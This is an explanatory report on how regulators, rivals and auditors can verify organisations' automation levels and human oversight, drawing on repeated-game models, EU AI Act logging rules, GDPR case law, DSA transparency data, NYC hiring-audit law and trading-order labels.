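# Audit logs, disclosures and attestations for monitoring rivals' automation levels

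## What has to be observed, and what a record of human involvement must prove

Companies and governments let software make many decisions that their staff used to make, such as whether to grant a loan, which share order to send, or which change to merge into a program. An organisation's automation level is how much of a defined set of decisions or tasks machines handle, and how much people direct or review them. AI developers that report on their own research grade it on a scale. Human oversight means that a person understands what a system is doing and has the time and authority to change or stop it. Oversight costs wages and slows work, so an organisation that keeps it may fall behind a rival that has quietly given it up. Monitoring automation levels means trying to detect such changes through records and statements that a verifier (a regulator, a rival, an auditor or the public) can check.

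Suppose two online lenders of the same size each receive 10,000 applications a day. A model recommends an answer to each application, and 20 employees review recommendations before they go out. Both boards would rather keep the reviewers, who catch mistakes that could discredit the whole industry. But neither would keep them if the other lender had secretly let its model decide alone, because that lender would answer faster and at lower cost. Each therefore promises human review for as long as its competitor does the same. However, an outsider cannot tell from a loan decision whether anyone considered it before it went out.

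At least one real company, the AI developer Anthropic, has publicly taken the lenders' position. In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic writes that it expects it would slow or temporarily pause its work if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. The essay treats detectability as a lower standard than verifiability, and says that even detection is much harder with AI than with other technologies. Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that continues while others pause could take the lead.

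### Logs, disclosures, attestations and their readers

A decision log records each decision as it happens, along with its time, the input behind it and the system or person that made it. A disclosure is an organisation's statement about its own automation level, whether required by law or voluntary. An attestation is a statement that a named person, device or auditor backs and that others can check, for example through a digital signature. For one of the lenders, the log would have 10,000 rows a day. The sentence "our staff review every decision" in its annual report would be a disclosure. A signed letter from an accounting firm that had tested a sample of the rows would be an attestation, useful mainly because the firm would be risking its own reputation.

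Who reads the evidence matters as much as its form. A regulator can compel a lender to hand over its log and can keep it confidential. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) rates data on the use of AI in high-stakes decisions as highly sensitive because it exposes a company's strategy. It recommends that governments build systems for confidential reporting, potentially as industry-wide aggregates, but an aggregate is of little use to a lender that wants to know about one competitor. Rivals have the strongest interest in a firm's log, and they are the last people the firm would show it to. States have the same difficulty, and some scholars of arms control think arms control agreements are rare because the openness that would prove a state's compliance also exposes that state. A regulator that held both lenders' logs could partly solve this problem by telling each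 lender only whether the other still passes.

The public is in an even weaker position. In a 1985 book on arms control for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Allan Krass thought that most people would never be able to judge monitoring technologies for themselves, even with full information. The public therefore needs an attestation from somebody it has reason to trust.

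### What "a human was involved" can mean

If a log lists a reviewer's name beside every loan, it proves at most that someone was present with the case open. Whether she was informed depends on what the screen showed her and whether she could understand it. Timestamps can partly establish whether she had enough time for each case. Her ability to refuse is the hardest to document. If her bonus shrinks each time she overrides the model, her authority is only formal, and an ordinary log would not reveal this.

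Past refusals are some evidence of that ability. Their absence is ambiguous, because a reviewer who never refuses may be working with an excellent model or may be rubber-stamping, which means approving without paying enough attention to be able to refuse.

Chan and colleagues similarly define oversight as the extent to which an actor understands a process and exercises informed control over it. They distinguish the capacity for oversight from actual oversight, because a company may have the staff but skip the work to save money or through negligence. They also warn that companies define review differently, from a quick glance to a detailed audit. Both lenders could therefore truthfully report that people review every loan, yet be describing different activities.

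Two of their proposed measures get closer to the substance of human involvement. The first is a permission list of the actions AI systems may take at each level of human approval, including no approval. The list documents the rules but doesn't show whether the firm follows them. The second is a count of defects in machine-made output, sorted by how much review the output received. If reviewed work is as faulty as unreviewed work, the review probably added little, though a firm that sends its riskiest cases to people could show the same pattern even if review helped.

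### How often a check must catch a cheat

The lenders can use a check that sometimes fails. The theory of repeated games, which studies rivals who meet again and again, gives a minimum for how often the check must work.

Let a lender earn T per period if it secretly automates while the other keeps its reviewers, R if both keep oversight, and P if both automate, with T > R > P. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a lender puts on next period's profit relative to this period's. The detection probability p is the chance, per period, that the rival discovers a secret removal of oversight. A lender that keeps its word earns R in every period, which is worth R/(1−δ) in total. A cheat earns T each period until the rival finds out, and P for ever after, because the rival then automates too. The value V of cheating therefore satisfies

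V = T + δ[(1−p)V + pP/(1−δ)]

Restraint holds if R/(1−δ) is at least V, which rearranges to

p ≥ (1−δ)(T−R) / (δ(R−P))

With T=5, R=3 and P=1, a patient lender with δ=0.9 stays honest if p is at least 0.11. At that minimum, a cheating lender would go nine periods on average before discovery and still gain nothing. The minimum p rises to 0.67 at δ=0.6 and exceeds 1 below δ=0.5, so even certain detection would not keep such an impatient lender honest.

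The formula assumes that detection is equally likely in every period, however carefully the cheat hides, and that the rival reacts at once and never forgives. It also requires R > P, which does not hold in the basic game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Two unsafe players there earn 2 each per round and two safe ones earn 1, an ordering that game theorists call Deadlock. Monitoring cannot sustain restraint with payoffs like these, because a cheat loses nothing by being exposed. Once the game adds an accumulating risk of ruin, mutual safety is worth 59 in total to each player, while mutual unsafe play is worth 68 multiplied by the chance of escaping ruin. Mutual safety is therefore better when the risk exceeds about 13 percent.

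Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, drop another assumption, that a cheat keeps no advantage after discovery. In their model, two firms each choose a speed of development between zero and one, while safety research advances at a fixed slower speed g. If a firm's internal progress stays hidden for a time L, a firm that races in secret gets L(1−g) ahead before its rival can respond, and it keeps that lead. If the risk of disaster is low enough, restraint fails however short the lag is. At intermediate risk, restraint survives only if L stays below a critical length, and if the risk is high enough, restraint can survive any lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, outside examiners who track a developer's internal work, to shorten the lag. For the lenders, this means that a log a regulator opens once a year may be worth much less than one it can read every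 week, even if both eventually expose the same cheats.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a similar problem between two powers that agree to pause frontier AI. The paper assigns illustrative payoffs of 3.2 to a secret advance that goes unanswered, 2.5 to mutual restraint and 1.0 to an open race. A cheat caught in time for a response to help also gets 1.0. Deterrence then needs only a 32 percent chance of catching the cheat in time, because at that chance cheating is worth about 2.5, the same as restraint. Gan acknowledges that a country that cheats anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. A check that is good enough to deter cheating can therefore still be far too weak to stop a rival that miscalculates.

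Neither side will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement. Computing power keeps growing during Gan's pause, so the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to under 6 by month 24. As this time shrinks, the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes more expensive, and in the baseline neither country is willing to pay for it after month 18.9. If monitoring costs twice as much, they never reach an agreement.

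### What false alarms do

Real checks also raise false alarms, for example when a reviewer forgets to log in or a server drops a day of records. Suppose a false alarm occurs with probability f per period while both lenders comply, and any alarm ends the agreement for good. By the same algebra, the minimum detection probability rises by f(T−P)/(R−P). With f at 0.05 and δ at 0.9, it rises from 0.11 to 0.21. Two honest lenders would lose their agreement after 20 periods on average, and it would be worth about 31 percent less to them from the start.

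Punishing for a limited time softens this. The standard treatment, *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984), models a cartel whose members can see the market price but not each other's output. The price drops if somebody overproduces, but also if demand is weak. The members agree on a trigger price, and whenever the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time before resuming collusion. In equilibrium no member ever cheats and every member knows this, but the price wars still happen, because overproducing would become profitable if members ignored low prices. In one illustration, with figures close to estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s, a ten-week price war breaks out about once a year.

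The lesson also applies to the lenders, but their equivalent of a price war would be a period of lending without human review, and borrowers would suffer much of the harm.

One alternative is to wait for more evidence. In *Test-then-Punish*, Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) study players who agree to randomise between actions. No single action proves a breach, so the players run a statistical test before they punish. This can sustain cooperation if the players are patient enough. It would suit lenders that had agreed to review a random quarter of their loans, since they could infer nothing from one unreviewed loan, but a month of unreviewed loans would be strong evidence of a breach.

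A better check does not necessarily produce clearer alarms, either. Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, derived several such paradoxes for countries with no third party to enforce their agreement, and O'Neill's *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* explains one of them. If a reliable system deters rivals from cheating, its alarms are more likely to be false. Suppose a rival cheats in one period out of five, and a crude check catches half of all cheating and gives a false alarm in 5 percent of the periods without cheating. Then 71 percent of its alarms are correct. If a new check catches 90 percent of cheating and gives a false alarm in only 2 percent of the periods without it, but the rival now cheats in just one period out of a hundred, only 31 percent of the alarms are correct. This happens even though the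 new check is better in every respect that matters to the lenders. They would do well to agree beforehand on what follows an alarm, because the alarm alone will often not establish who is at fault.

### The review-time bound

One check needs hardly any access to a log. If a real review takes at least a certain time, staff hours limit how many decisions people can have reviewed:

reviewed share ≤ (reviewers × hours per reviewer) / (decisions × minimum review time)

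Suppose each lender's 20 reviewers spend 6 hours a day each on reviews, for a total of 7,200 minutes. At 3 minutes a case, they can review 2,400 cases, which is 24 percent of 10,000. A lender that claims to review all of them would need 84 reviewers, or would have to justify spending an average of 43 seconds on each loan.

A claim above the bound is false, but a claim below it may also be false, because reviewers can spend their hours on something else. Most of the argument will be about the minimum time. A lender will say that good software lets its staff judge a simple case in 20 seconds, which may be true for some cases, so the verifier needs a figure from timed trials that the lender did not run. Lenders also have a reason to inflate their headcounts.

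Rising output lowers the maximum share of work that people can review, even if a company keeps all its reviewers. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that human code review has become a bottleneck. The company cautions that lines of code overstate the productivity gain. Still, if review hours and time per line stayed the same, eight times as much code would cut the share that people can read to an eighth of what it was. Anthropic now has an automated reviewer read proposed changes before they merge. This may well catch bugs, but it does not count towards a bound on human review.

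### Five ways a mechanism can fail

Gaming a check means meeting its literal requirements while defeating its purpose. Some of the failures below are gaming, and some can result from carelessness. A remedy for one failure often does nothing to fix the others.

1. False entries. A script attaches a reviewer's name to loans that nobody opened.
2. Missing entries. Every row in the log is true, but the lender sends its urgent applications through a channel that the log does not cover. A verifier who checks the rows one by one will find no fault in them.
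3. Empty human acts. A real employee opens a real case and approves it four seconds later. The log is accurate and nothing is missing from it.
4. Behaviour that changes when watched. The lender fills the review desk for the week of the inspection, or its software recognises the inspector's test applications and routes them to a person.
5. A verifier who is not independent. The lender chooses and pays the auditor, who stands to lose the contract by reporting any of the other four.

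## Decision logs and oversight documents required by law

If the two lenders do business in the European Union, the law will soon require them to keep logs. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, treats some uses of AI as high-risk. Annex III lists stand-alone uses such as ranking job applicants and judging whether a person is creditworthy. The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it at work. A lender that buys its scoring model is a deployer, and one that builds its own is both.

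### What the log has to contain

Article 12, on record-keeping, requires high-risk systems to technically allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime, according to the consolidated text of July 2026 reproduced in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*. The systems must be able to record events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the product after sale, or help the deployer monitor its operation. For most systems, the article does not name specific log fields.

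For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, Article 12(3) of the EU AI Act lists fields that the logs must contain, including the identity of the people who verified each result. Article 14(5) requires this verification and bars deployers from acting on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the double check for police, migration, border and asylum authorities, who are probably among the main users, if the check is deemed disproportionate.

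| Item | Remote biometric identification | Hiring or credit scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end of each use | Required | Not listed |
| Input that led to a match | Required | Not listed |
| Identity of the people who verified the result | Required | Not listed |
| Time each person spent on it | Not listed | Not listed |
| Whether anyone changed the result, and why | Not listed | Not listed |

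A hiring system's log could therefore consist of an applicant number, a model version, a score and a timestamp. It would not have to record the recruiter's name, whether she opened the application, how long she spent on it, what her screen showed or whether she disagreed with the score. A credit system's log could omit the same details about its reviewers, so a lender that dismissed all of them last month could hand over a log with the same columns as before.

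People who work on compliance sometimes read Article 12 as requiring more than it does. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a design for software that finds gaps in a company's compliance, treats an operator ID as a mandatory field in every log. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company whose new logging system recorded which client organisation had used its AI but not which person. The paper identifies this as a gap under Article 12(3)(d) and warns that closing it might conflict with data privacy. Read literally, the article does not require a company that sells hiring or credit software to close this gap.

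### The interaction-trace gap

In 2026, *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argued that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI systems share the work. It attributes many serious failures to confusion about who was in charge or to oversight that nobody exercised, which these logs do not capture. The paper calls the missing information the interaction-trace gap and proposes a minimum set of records to fill it: transfers of authority, the system's declared and observed roles, oversight checkpoints, repairs after misunderstandings, signs that person and system shared an understanding of the task, and who owned the final decision.

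The comparison of declared and observed roles is the most useful of these for the lenders. If a lender declares that its model only advises, but the log shows the model's answer going out with no human step in between, the contradiction is visible in the log. The paper illustrates its scheme with an invented hiring process and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case about wrong fare information from an airline's chatbot. Neither example tests the scheme in a working company, and a company could presumably fake a checkpoint in the log as easily as any other event.

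The legal argument is also open to doubt. If the general duty in Article 12 already required logs to cover the people who check results, legislators would hardly have needed to add that requirement for biometric systems. A defender of the paper could reply that Article 12(3) only sets a minimum for one risky use, and that a deployer cannot monitor a system's operation without knowing when staff overrode it.

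*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) avoids this dispute by relying on Article 14, which covers human oversight. It accepts that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty, but adds that the log can still be useless as evidence that effective oversight was possible. This position seems safer, although regulators would have to demand better records case by case.

A technical standard could settle much of this, because companies that follow a harmonised European standard are legally presumed to comply. ISO and IEC have been drafting a standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which European standard-setters planned to use for Article 12. If its list of fields omits the reviewer, most companies' logs probably will too.

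Industry formats are no guarantee either. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*</br>

One source describes a signed record of the AI sessions behind a software change. The record's "owner" field is mandatory, but its field for human reviewers is optional, and in the worked example the owner and the reviewer are the same person. The source also cautions that a valid signature does not prove that the record is true or complete. Article 12 does not require tamper-proof logs, as Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out.

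### Oversight and retention

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's answer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

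For hiring and credit systems, neither article sets a minimum review time, share of decisions that people must review or number of reviewers, and Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. A lender could therefore assign 20 well-trained reviewers to 10,000 applications a day and have oversight documents that look adequate, even though the reviewers could properly review only about a quarter of the applications. A regulator might still argue that such oversight is not effective, but would need the staff rosters as well as the log to do so.

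*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies tend to offer an organisation chart as proof of oversight. It recommends that they name the reviewer, specify what she may decide, when she should intervene and where she escalates a case, and record what happens when the system behaves abnormally. This would be much better evidence of her authority, though the first four items still describe what should happen rather than what did.

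Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. An authority that inspects a lender once a year could therefore find that the lender has lawfully deleted half the year's entries. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial law already requires, and the Act treats their compliance with financial governance rules as fulfilling its monitoring duty. In practice, how long many lenders keep logs and how closely they monitor their systems will depend on financial supervisors.

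### Systems that escape the high-risk rules

A provider can avoid these duties by claiming that its system does not materially influence decisions. Article 6(3), as given on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm and is intended to do at least one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of finished human work, detect patterns in past human decisions without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result, or prepare for an assessment. A system that profiles people is always high-risk, so the lenders could seldom use the exemption for the credit score itself, which usually evaluates a person's finances.

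The European Commission's *Employment* page, a list of worked examples, exempts hiring tools that schedule interviews or confirm professional licences. It does not exempt background-check software that sorts applicants into risk categories, which it notes can heavily influence who advances even when the process formally includes human review. In another example, drivers on a ride-hailing platform can appeal against their pay, but the algorithm decides it in practice and appeals rarely change anything. An authority can measure how often these appeals succeed.

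The obvious way to game the exemption is to add a person to the process on paper. The European Commission's draft guidelines state that a provider cannot make a system low-risk "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", as quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). However, the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) also state that they are not binding, and the provider makes the first assessment itself.

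A provider that considers its system not to be high-risk must document that assessment, show it to authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Omnibus, amended the law in July 2026. It kept the registration duty but deleted two items from the form, including a short summary of the reasons for the provider's assessment. Rivals can still see in the database which of the four conditions the provider claims to meet.

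The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules because standards and national authorities were not ready on time. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, including those used in hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A lender that installs its scoring model before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design could therefore avoid the logging duty for years.

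Nobody has yet had to comply with Article 12, so the best evidence on how companies behave under such duties comes from two laws that already apply.

### How platforms label their own decisions

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give a reason whenever they remove a post, reduce its visibility or suspend an account. All but the smallest platforms must also send these reasons to the Transparency Database, which the Commission opened to the public in September 2023. Each entry records whether software detected the content and whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated. Few laws make companies publish an automation level for every decision.

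*The DSA's Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2025) analysed all 353.12 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms in the EU submitted in the database's first 100 days, and compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports. It found that a considerable fraction of the data was inconsistent and that X had the most inconsistencies. X labelled none of its decisions as automated, although its transparency report described automated moderation.

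Kaushal and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, combined a legal analysis with a study of 131 million statements from November 2023. They concluded that the database had made moderation somewhat more transparent, but that compliance remained problematic because the database's structure left platforms so much discretion. For example, if software hides a post and an employee confirms the decision after a glance an hour later, one platform might label the decision partially automated and another not automated, and both could defend the choice. The label "partially automated" can cover anything from a spelling filter to a model whose decisions an employee only confirms with a click.

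A second statement by X exposed the company, and the Act allows another comparison because the largest platforms must also publish how many people they assign to content moderation. Suppose a platform reports 1,000 moderators, each of whom reviews posts for six hours a day. At 30 seconds a post, they can make at most 720,000 decisions a day. If the platform labels two million daily decisions as not automated, either some of the labels are wrong or the reviews are much shorter than 30 seconds. The true limit is lower, because moderators also spend time on posts that they leave alone. A platform could respond by exaggerating its staff numbers, but it would then have to keep two false statements consistent.

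### When claiming human discretion removes the duty

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or classifies candidates for jobs and promotions. Employers who use such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces discretionary decision-making, which the city's rules define as relying on the score alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer who decides that its recruiters give the score less weight than this does not have to publish anything under the law, including that decision.

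For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. They found 18 bias audits (4.6 percent of employers) and 13 notices to candidates (3.3 percent). These figures do not show how many employers broke the law, because a missing audit could mean that the employer uses no automated hiring tool, believes its recruiters have enough discretion that the law does not apply, or is ignoring the law. The researchers call this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell which explanation is correct.

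The published audits may also overrepresent favorable results. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in American discrimination cases. The ratio divides the rate at which a tool selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. Employers with worse results may have concluded that the law did not apply to them, though Wright and colleagues could not confirm this.

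The regulator did not do much better. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, an audit of the city department responsible. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and received only two in two years. Candidates are unlikely to complain about a tool if no one has told them about it, and when the auditors called the city's hotline with test complaints, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department.

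By comparison, the EU's exemption is harder to use without disclosing it, since the provider must at least register its claim. Both laws still give a company a reason to overstate human involvement, because the claim spares it further duties. The lenders should give little weight to such a statement unless the company would face consequences for being caught in a false one.

### The token reviewer and the SCHUFA judgment

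Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, specific laws and explicit consent, mostly with a right to human intervention. Because the right covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, companies have an incentive to add a token reviewer who approves whatever the system recommends.

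The EU's data protection authorities rejected this manoeuvre in their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions. Human involvement counts only if it is meaningful and the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidelines also advise companies to record in their impact assessment how much humans are involved and at what stage. This record comes closer to what the lenders need than anything in Article 12, but it describes the general process rather than each decision.

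In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-634/21, which concerned credit scoring by the German agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells the score to banks. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency gave her the score and a general outline of the method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it had only prepared information and that the bank had made the decision.

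The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to grant the loan. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The Court reasoned that counting only the bank's final step would leave a gap in protection, because the agency would fall outside Article 22 and the bank would not have the information the woman wanted.

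This helps a verifier, who can measure how closely a bank's decisions follow the scores but would find it hard to prove whether a reviewer thought about a case. If a lender refuses 98 percent of applicants below a certain score and almost nobody above it, a regulator can see this without interviewing reviewers. The figure is not conclusive, because careful reviewers might agree with an accurate score nearly every time. The Court also set no percentage for "strongly". A lender trying to look less dependent on the model could have its staff overrule it in a few cases where little money is at stake, so a regulator should weight overrides by the amount involved.

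### Who may see the records

Under Article 21 of the AI Act, a provider must give a competent authority access to its logs on a reasoned request. Article 26 requires deployers to cooperate with authorities but does not explicitly mention log access. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality agencies, can obtain records made under the Act if they need them for their mandate. Under the Omnibus, these bodies request the records from the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, which must obtain them from the company where necessary. All of these authorities must protect trade secrets.

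People affected by a decision have narrower rights, which let them learn about their own case but not about others. Article 86 of the AI Act will entitle many of them to an explanation of the system's role in the decision, and the GDPR already entitles them to meaningful information about the logic of solely automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must submit the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

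A rival has no right to see any of these records. The closest provision is an Omnibus rule for systems supervised by the AI Office, the Commission's own regulator for certain AI systems. The Office must publish its decisions on non-compliance, including the names of the parties, the main content and any penalties. A rival would therefore learn of a breach only after the investigation had ended, when the company in breach might already have gained its lead. The two lenders would normally answer to national authorities instead, and the Act gives neither lender a way to ask whether the other still keeps its reviewers.

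## Trading records that say whether a person or an algorithm decided

Stock and futures markets already require firms to state whether a person or an algorithm was responsible for each order or trade. Article 12 of the AI Act does not require such a label for hiring and credit systems. Regulators wanted the trading labels to help trace market abuse, not to measure human oversight, but the lenders can still draw on years of evidence about how reliable such labels are.

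### One order under the EU's rules

Suppose a trader at a bank in Paris decides to buy 50,000 shares for the bank's own account. She gives the order to an execution algorithm, a program that splits large orders into small ones and chooses when and where to send them. Under the EU's market rules, MiFID II and MiFIR, the bank must report the resulting trades to its national regulator by the end of the next working day. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017) lists what each report must contain.

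Field 57 identifies the person or algorithm within the firm responsible for the investment decision. Here that is the trader, so the bank enters her country code and national identifier. Field 59 identifies the person or algorithm responsible for the execution, here the algorithm. The firm must give each algorithm its own code, use it consistently and never reuse it for another algorithm, so a regulator can follow one algorithm through years of trades. If a model had also chosen the shares, its code would replace the trader's identifier in field 57. The EU imposed a similar duty on crypto-asset firms in 2025 (Official Journal of the EU, *Identification of a person or computer algorithm*, 2025).

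Each field holds only one answer. When a person and an algorithm are both involved in the execution, the firm decides which was primarily responsible, using criteria it set in advance. For investment decisions, the regulation addresses cases where several people decide together, but not cases where a person acts on a model's recommendation. A fund manager who approves her model's suggestions within seconds could probably appear in field 57 as the person responsible for thousands of trades.

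### The tag on a futures order

Since June 2011, CME Group, which runs the large Chicago futures exchanges, has required every order to carry a tag with the value 1 for manual or 0 for automated. CME Group's *Manual/Automated Trading Indicator* (2020) defines an order as manual if an individual enters it directly, typically by keyboard, mouse or touch screen, and it goes to the exchange in one piece. An order is automated if a computer generates it or manages how it reaches the exchange. An order that a trader types into an execution algorithm therefore counts as automated, even though a person decided to trade.

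The definitions give these results in five cases:

| What happens | EU field 57 (decision) | EU field 59 (execution) | CME tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trader decides and sends the order straight to the exchange | Trader | Trader | Manual |
| A trader decides and an algorithm splits up the order | Trader | Usually the algorithm | Automated |
| A trader types in whatever a model recommends | Unclear, probably the trader | Trader | Manual |
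| An algorithm decides and trades while a person watches | Algorithm | Algorithm | Automated |
| An algorithm decides and trades while nobody watches | Algorithm | Algorithm | Automated |

The lenders would care most about the difference between the last two rows, but those rows have the same label. A lender whose staff approve the model's answers without checking them would resemble the third row, where the label overstates human involvement.

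The labels make it possible to measure how automated a whole market is. Staff of the US futures regulator, the CFTC (2019), analysed manual and automated orders in 30 futures contracts from 2013 to 2018. According to the National Law Review's summary, the automated share rose in every market, and Gizmodo reported that livestock was the only market where it was still below 70 percent. Another CFTC series, by the economists Richard Haynes and John Roberts, counts trades made outside the electronic system as a separate group, so the total still includes them. Both sets of figures cover whole markets, so a firm cannot use them to look up a competitor.

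### The flash crash and the Consolidated Audit Trail

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell almost 1,000 points, mostly within minutes, and then recovered most of the loss. The CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, took nearly five months to publish a full reconstruction of events. Exchanges and brokers had kept separate records in different formats, with no shared identifier to link records of the same order across firms.

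The regulators' report traced the start of the crash to a fund company's sale of 75,000 stock index futures, worth about $4.1 billion, through an execution algorithm. The company had set the algorithm to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Other researchers dispute how much this sale contributed. If a firm reported such a sale in the EU's format today, it would probably name a person for the decision and an algorithm for the execution. Neither field would show that the algorithm had no price limit, or whether anyone was watching as prices fell.

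The SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail within weeks of the crash and adopted the rule in 2012, but brokers only began reporting to it in 2020. They report when they receive, change, pass on, cancel or execute an order, and a central database combines these reports into a single history. The trail covers US stocks and options (XBRL International, *SEC opens broad review of the Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2026), so it would not contain the futures sale of 2010. It also has no counterpart to the EU's field 57.

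The Consolidated Audit Trail has cost far more than planned. PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails* (2026) puts the 2016 estimate at $55.8 million a year and the 2025 budget at more than $248 million. A federal appeals court struck down the trail's funding model during a dispute of several years between regulators and the industry, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback* (2025). In March 2026, the SEC approved a new model that charges by the number of shares traded, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Approves New Fee Model for Stock Trade Audit Trail* (2026). That month it also approved cost-saving changes, including shorter data retention and fewer reporting duties, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026). The 2026 budget is about $156 million.

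The trail's future is undecided. In April 2026 the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) invited comments on the trail's funding, technology, privacy and security. SIFMA, a securities industry lobby group, argues in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* that the SEC should pay for the trail from its own budget. FINRA (2026), the brokers' self-regulatory body, has filed for fees to cover the trail's costs until December. A shared log of 10,000 loans a day would be tiny by comparison, but the lenders could expect similar arguments about who pays for it and who may see their customers' data.

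### What an exchange can check

An exchange receives every order on its market because an order has no effect until it arrives there. CME also requires firms to keep a complete record of every message for five years. The record must include times, to the millisecond, that the person entering the order cannot alter. An investigator can compare this record with the exchange's own.

If the Paris bank buys its shares from another EU bank, both banks report the trade, and regulators can compare the time, price and quantity in the two reports. The comparison works only because both banks synchronise their clocks and use the same identifiers for firms, people and securities. Firms must also regularly check their reports against their own trading records and promptly tell the regulator about any errors.

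None of this confirms that the label is true. The seller does not know whether a person or an algorithm decided for the buyer, and trading on CME is anonymous. CME's system rejects an order whose tag is neither 0 nor 1, but according to CME Group's *Point of Order Origination*, later audits check whether the value is true. CME Group's *Upcoming CME Direct Excel Order Entry Update* (2021) requires traders who send orders from a spreadsheet to supply the value themselves.

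The exchange ICE Futures U.S. automatically marks orders from its own web and mobile screens as manual, according to ICE's *IFUS Tag 1028 FAQ*. If a program operated one of these screens, its orders would presumably be marked manual too. An exchange could detect a program that entered orders faster than a person can, such as 50 a second, but the program could avoid detection by slowing down.

### What wrong labels have cost

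CME Group's *Notice of Summary Action* (2023) records a $10,000 fine against Interactive Brokers, a large electronic broker, for violations in the first three months of that year. The firm had sent inaccurate manual or automated labels, used one team identifier across several shifts, and failed to show that it could effectively monitor an automated system whenever it was running.

DV Trading paid $2,000 for failing to correctly identify the person who entered manual messages, according to CME Group's *Notice of Summary Action* (2021). Citigroup's brokerage arm faced action twice under the rule on identifying operators, according to CME Group's *Notice of Summary Action* (September 2021) and *Notice of Summary Action* (July 2024).

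These summary fines range from $1,000 to $10,000 per offence for firms, according to CME Group (2020). Suppose a firm saves a salary of $150,000 a year by leaving its night-time algorithm unattended and sending a false identifier. If CME treated each quarter's false entries as one offence, as it seems to have done with Interactive Brokers, four maximum fines would cost the firm $40,000 a year. The firm would still save $110,000 a year even if CME caught it every quarter. However, CME Group's *Summary Fines for Reporting Infractions* (2013) allows the exchange to refer egregious cases for formal charges.

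Penalties have been larger when a false identity accompanied other misconduct. One trader received a $100,000 fine and a three-month suspension for using colleagues' identifiers to place large orders he did not intend to trade, the National Law Review reported. Andrew Middlebrooks also received a $100,000 fine, over charges that he failed to supervise an employee and let him enter orders under Middlebrooks's identifier, according to FX News Group's *Trader to pay $100k fine for violations of CME rules*.

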